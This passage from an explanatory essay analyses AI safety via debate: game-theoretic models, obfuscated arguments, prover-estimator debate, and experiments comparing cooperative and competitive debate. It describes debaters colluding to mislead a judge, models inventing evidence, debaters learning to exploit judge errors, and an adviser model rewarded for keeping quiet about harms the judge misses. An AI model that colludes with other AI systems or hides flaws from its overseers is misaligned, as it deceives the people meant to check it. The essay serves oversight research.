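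Repeating the debate can remove the protection even when *d* is small. At *d* = 0.2, two debaters who always lie get 0.5 each per debate, compared with 0.3 if they always tell the truth. A debater who breaks the arrangement gains 0.3 once and, if both are truthful from then on, loses 0.2 in every later debate. If the debaters remember earlier debates and care about later ones, they can both keep lying, much like in the truce that shared rewards made possible.

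### A third debater

In Sornwanee's model, adding a third debater removes the judge's protection. Two pieces of evidence for one answer then outweigh a single piece for the other in every round, so the majority wins and the truth's slight advantage no longer affects the outcome.

With a third debater, Carol, and *d* still at 0.2, Carol decides the result if Alice and Bob have given different answers. She will share the win with one other debater whichever side she takes, so she lies, because she gets 0.5 by supporting the lie and 0.3 by supporting the truth. If Alice has told the truth, Bob can therefore lie and get 0.5 with Carol's support. If he told the truth instead, Carol would agree and he would get a third of the prize minus 0.2, or about 0.13. Alice can see that a truthful answer would leave her in the minority with nothing, so she lies as well, and all three share the win. The same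 reasoning applies for any *d* above zero.

With two debaters, Bob can expose Alice's lie and take the whole prize. If Carol joins as a third debater, she gets half the prize whether she exposes the lie or supports it, so even a slight preference decides which she does.

With four debaters, a tie is possible again, and the truth wins ties. If two of the first three debaters have lied, the last one gets half the prize by telling the truth, which creates a tie, and a third by lying with the majority. The full calculation shows that four debaters tell the truth only if *d* is less than the difference, one sixth.

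Sornwanee also proves a converse. Suppose the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, but the false answer is easier to support. Two debaters will then both give the false answer, because a debater who tells the truth loses to one who lies, while three debaters will all tell the truth. When the preference is weak in either direction, the result depends on which answer is easier to support if there are two debaters, and on what the debaters want if there are three. Irving and colleagues' central claim is also about which answer is easier to support.

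These results depend on the strong assumptions that the judge ignores the fact that the debaters chose their evidence, that the debaters foresee every later choice perfectly, and that their shared preference concerns only whether the final answer is right. The model omits tampering and Cohen's shortcut. It also does not predict how large *d* would be in a trained system, and developers would need to know at least its sign to decide whether a third debater would help.

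Still, the model is a counterexample to the broad claim that any departure from zero-sum incentives makes debate unsafe. Two debaters can share an interest in misleading the judge and still tell the truth, because each gains more by exposing the other. Kovařík made the narrower claim that departures would likely create a trade-off for debaters between pointing out flaws and protecting their total reward. The model has this trade-off for any *d* above zero, but it doesn't change the debaters' behavior when *d* is below ½, because exposing a lie always wins the entire prize. In an ordinary debate, many objections improve a debater's chances by only a few percentage points, so a much smaller shared interest would be enough to suppress them.

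## Limits of competitive debate and the case for cooperative debate

A debate can end with the wrong answer even if both debaters only want to win. The judge may run out of time before hearing enough of the evidence, or the honest debater may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. Kovařík's sub-problem C, making sure debaters only convince people of safe and useful things, covers both failures.

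### More facts than rounds

Kovařík and Carey study the shortage of time with a toy game called a feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on some of them. Each debater first gives an answer. In every round after that, each debater reveals the value of one feature, and the judge updates their belief using the rules of probability. Lying about a feature doesn't help a debater, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. A debater loses points the further its own answer is from the judge's final belief, and gains points the further the opponent's answer is from it, so the game is zero-sum.

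If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, both debaters do best by telling the truth. Either debater alone could reveal every relevant feature, so neither can keep the judge from reaching the right answer.

A debate can fail when the answer depends on just one more feature than a debater can reveal. Suppose the question is whether eleven locks are all open, and there are ten rounds. All the locks are open, but the judge initially thinks each has only a 1% chance of being open. A debater arguing for "yes" can show the judge ten open locks. The other debater reveals irrelevant features, so the judge is still 99% sure that the last lock is closed. Both debaters therefore do best by answering that there is a 1% chance that all the locks are open.

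Debate fails differently on other questions. Suppose the judge has to decide whether an odd number of eleven switches are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge learns nothing about the answer from seeing ten of them. Both debaters therefore answer 50%, which is off by 50 percentage points whether the true answer is yes or no. If the judge instead expects nearly all the switches to be off, they feel confident throughout but change their answer each time a debater reveals one that is on. A debater can also stall by pointing out an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely remedy. The judge believes the problem is real until the opponent spends a turn revealing the remedy.

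Some questions are much easier. Suppose each feature can affect the answer only half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the answer can vary by at most *L*, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is √*N* rounded down. This bound is *L*/8 after nine rounds and *L*/16 after sixteen.

Real debaters can also make claims about many features at once. If Alice could say "all eleven locks are open", Bob would have to name a closed one, and the judge could check that lock. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are critical to the success of debate. But these claims help only if the opponent can find the error in a false one.

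### Flaws that nobody can locate

In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that both debaters may know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

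Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he has to guess which. When he picks one, she divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up checking numbers that are not factors. He wants to win as much as he did in the earlier prime-counting example, where he could follow the error down to 91, but here he can't find the error. The judge then accepts a false claim because Bob couldn't refute it, even though the debaters' rewards are fully opposed.

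Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks down that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. In each round, Alice gains points if she correctly names the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities and loses points if she gets it wrong.

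Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't do better than pick one at random. It will probably be true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does this again in the next round, his error will be at most 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

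The two debaters have different tasks, but their payoffs are still zero-sum, as they are with cross-examination.

Bob can attack a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims, which puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee that an honest prover wins only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't create a large doubt about the conclusion. They measure this with a number *ρ*. If the chance of error in each subclaim is at most *ε*, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most *ρ* × *ε*. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a *ρ* of 4, so a 5% doubt about each study creates at most a 20% doubt about the majority. For a claim that fails if any one of ten subclaims fails, *ρ* is 10.

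The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the breakdown. At a depth of 3, this is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the claim with ten essential parts. If every way of breaking down a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments on average, using computation comparable to the prover's, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

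### Choosing the questions

A commenter asked Kovařík for examples of questions that would be safe to debate. He assumed that the debaters could not manipulate the judge and sorted questions by how well people can judge the answers. He was fairly confident in people's ability to judge mathematical proofs, and thought many of these could be definitely safe. He considered questions that are vague or play on people's biases very likely unsafe, such as how to decide on the future of the universe, or where he should go on vacation, the question Irving and colleagues had used to illustrate debate. He thought "what is a reasonable way of curing cancer?" was probably safe, but he would not bet all his money on it. He also noted that a question is safer if less depends on its answer.

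Obfuscated arguments complicate this ranking. The debate about the large number can fail even though the question is mathematical and the judge can check any single division. A question is safe only if the judge is competent and the honest debater can lead the judge to the flaw. Feature debates and the stability condition describe such questions precisely in idealised models, but they don't give developers an easy way to tell whether a question about cancer is safe.

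### The theory behind cooperative debate

All of these remedies keep opposed rewards. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that the opposed rewards are themselves the problem. They compare three kinds of debate between language models. In competitive debate, each debater defends an assigned answer and tries to make the judge choose it. In consensus-seeking debate, the debaters try to agree. In cooperative debate, which Chen and colleagues propose, each debater tries to give the judge new and true information.

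Chen and colleagues argue that competition alone doesn't guarantee that debate will reduce the judge's mistakes. Each debater cares only about the verdict and can say anything without penalty. If the judge ignores both debaters, neither gains by being informative, and if neither is informative, the judge loses nothing by ignoring them. In this outcome, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the judge makes as many mistakes as without the debate.

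In consensus-seeking debate, the debaters drop points on which they disagree, and the judge makes more mistakes if those points would have corrected the verdict. In cooperative debate, each debater's ideal reward is how much its message reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove that, allowing for ties, the judge's error rate is lowest with cooperative debate and highest with competitive debate.

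However, this ranking compares competitive debate at its worst equilibrium with the other two at their best. Consensus-seeking debate also has bad equilibria. For example, if two debaters always agree that "there is an error", whatever the evidence, their agreement gives the judge no information. If the comparison also used the best equilibrium of competitive debate, the proof would no longer rank competitive debate last.

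The babbling argument also assumes that the judge can't check what the debaters say. In a feature debate with enough rounds, every equilibrium leads to the truth, because an honest debater can show the judge all the relevant features and gains by doing so. Irving and colleagues designed debate to end in something the judge can check, such as whether 7 divides 91. So the babbling equilibrium is mainly a danger in debates that never reach anything the judge can check.

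### Looking for errors in GPT-4's answers

Chen and colleagues tested the three kinds of debate on answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets given requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. In each debate, one debater argued that the answer contained an error and the other argued that it did not. The judge was another instance of the first debater's model.

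They scored the verdicts with F2, which combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged answers that really contain an error, with recall (*R*), the share of faulty answers that the judge flags. The formula, 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), gives more weight to recall. These are the average scores, out of 100, over ten runs with different random seeds:

| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better single model | Cooperative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
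|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Cooperative debate did best of the three in every pairing, although in one it did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. Competitive debate always did worse than the better single model. Chen and colleagues found that competitive debaters often invented evidence or made overconfident claims. The cooperative version skipped the debate when the two models already agreed, which could explain part of the gap, but competitive debate still did worse than cooperative debate when it skipped those cases too.

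F2 exaggerates the difference, though. About 62% of the GPT-4 answers contained an error, so a judge who flagged every answer without reading it would score about 89, higher than any average in the table. In a separate single run of the first pairing on the maths task, cooperative debate scored 90.1 and competitive debate 64.8. The published scores imply that, of 140 answers, the judge flagged 135 after cooperative debate, including all 87 faulty ones, and 84 after competitive debate, including 56 faulty ones. The judge was therefore right about 92 answers after cooperative debate and 81 after competitive debate, while flagging everything would have been right for 87. Cooperation still did better, but its main effect in this run was to make the judge flag almost everything.

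The set-up also differed from AI safety via debate in two ways that matter for the comparison. One competitive debater always had to argue for a falsehood, which the 2018 rules never require, and the debaters in the table are different models. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to different models making different mistakes. When they used two copies of GPT-4o-mini, cooperative debate averaged 80.9 and competitive debate 61.2, both below the 82.2 that the model scored alone.

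### Instructions and rewards

Kovařík wanted debate to help people find flaws in an AI system's answers, and Chen and colleagues tested exactly that. Their result doesn't count against his argument, because their cooperative debaters hadn't learned from a shared reward. The debaters defended opposite answers, but a prompt told them to seek the truth together, check their own claims, accept each other's valid points and "surface decisive errors (in either side)". A model that follows these instructions will mention a flaw because the prompt asks it to, whereas Kovařík's argument is about an optimiser that mentions a flaw only if doing so raises its reward.

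Chen and colleagues leave training to future work and suggest rewarding debaters for the information they provide about the right answer. Calculating this reward requires knowing the right answer. Developers could train on questions with known answers and hope that the debaters behave the same way on others. If developers used the judge's verdict instead, both debaters could gain by making the judge more certain of the same falsehood. This would be the kind of shared reward Kovařík warned about.

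### Other tests of competitive debate

Competitive debate has done better in other studies. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues also reported cases that year in which debate helped the judge. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no extra information.

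In their own trial, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person judged only one debate, and by design about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a statistically insignificant change.

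Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but more than two in five final judgments were still wrong. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave no evidence that this was more than chance. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

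These debaters also followed prompts. Carro and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which developers trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. The training improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, even though their rewards were opposed.

### Two models trained to cooperate

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to cooperate. One model answers a user's request. The other labels the answer as unsafe, needlessly unhelpful or satisfactory, and gives feedback for revising any answer it doesn't label satisfactory. Both began as copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

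A third model acts as the judge during training. The answering model receives a reward of 1 if the judge finds its answer both safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The advising model's main reward, which it receives only if its label matches the judge's, is the change in the answering model's reward after the advice. It gains 1 by turning a bad answer into a good one and loses 1 by doing the reverse, so both models can gain from the same revision.

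On one set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. On a set of harmless prompts that look risky, refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Part of this improvement came simply from training the answering model. When Zhang and colleagues trained it alone on the same reward, unsafe answers fell to 13.2% and refusals to 11.9%, so adding the adviser reduced unsafe answers substantially but refusals only slightly.

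The reward rule gives the answering model no reason to plant flaws for its partner to fix, because a bad first answer earns it nothing. But the danger Kovařík described remains. If an answer is harmful in a way the judge misses, the answering model already has its full reward. If the adviser calls that answer unsafe, its label doesn't match the judge's, so it can't earn the reward for improvement, and in the first stage of training it also loses a separate reward for matching the judge. The adviser does at least as well by calling the answer satisfactory.

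Kovařík and Carey described such incentives in 2019 as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Here the two models don't need an agreement, because the rule rewards the adviser for seeing only what the judge sees. Zhang and colleagues measured safety, refusals, general ability and how often the adviser intervened, but did not test whether the models had learned to exploit the judge's blind spots. Their results show that cooperative training can work when the judge recognises most bad answers, but debate is meant for questions where the judge can't.
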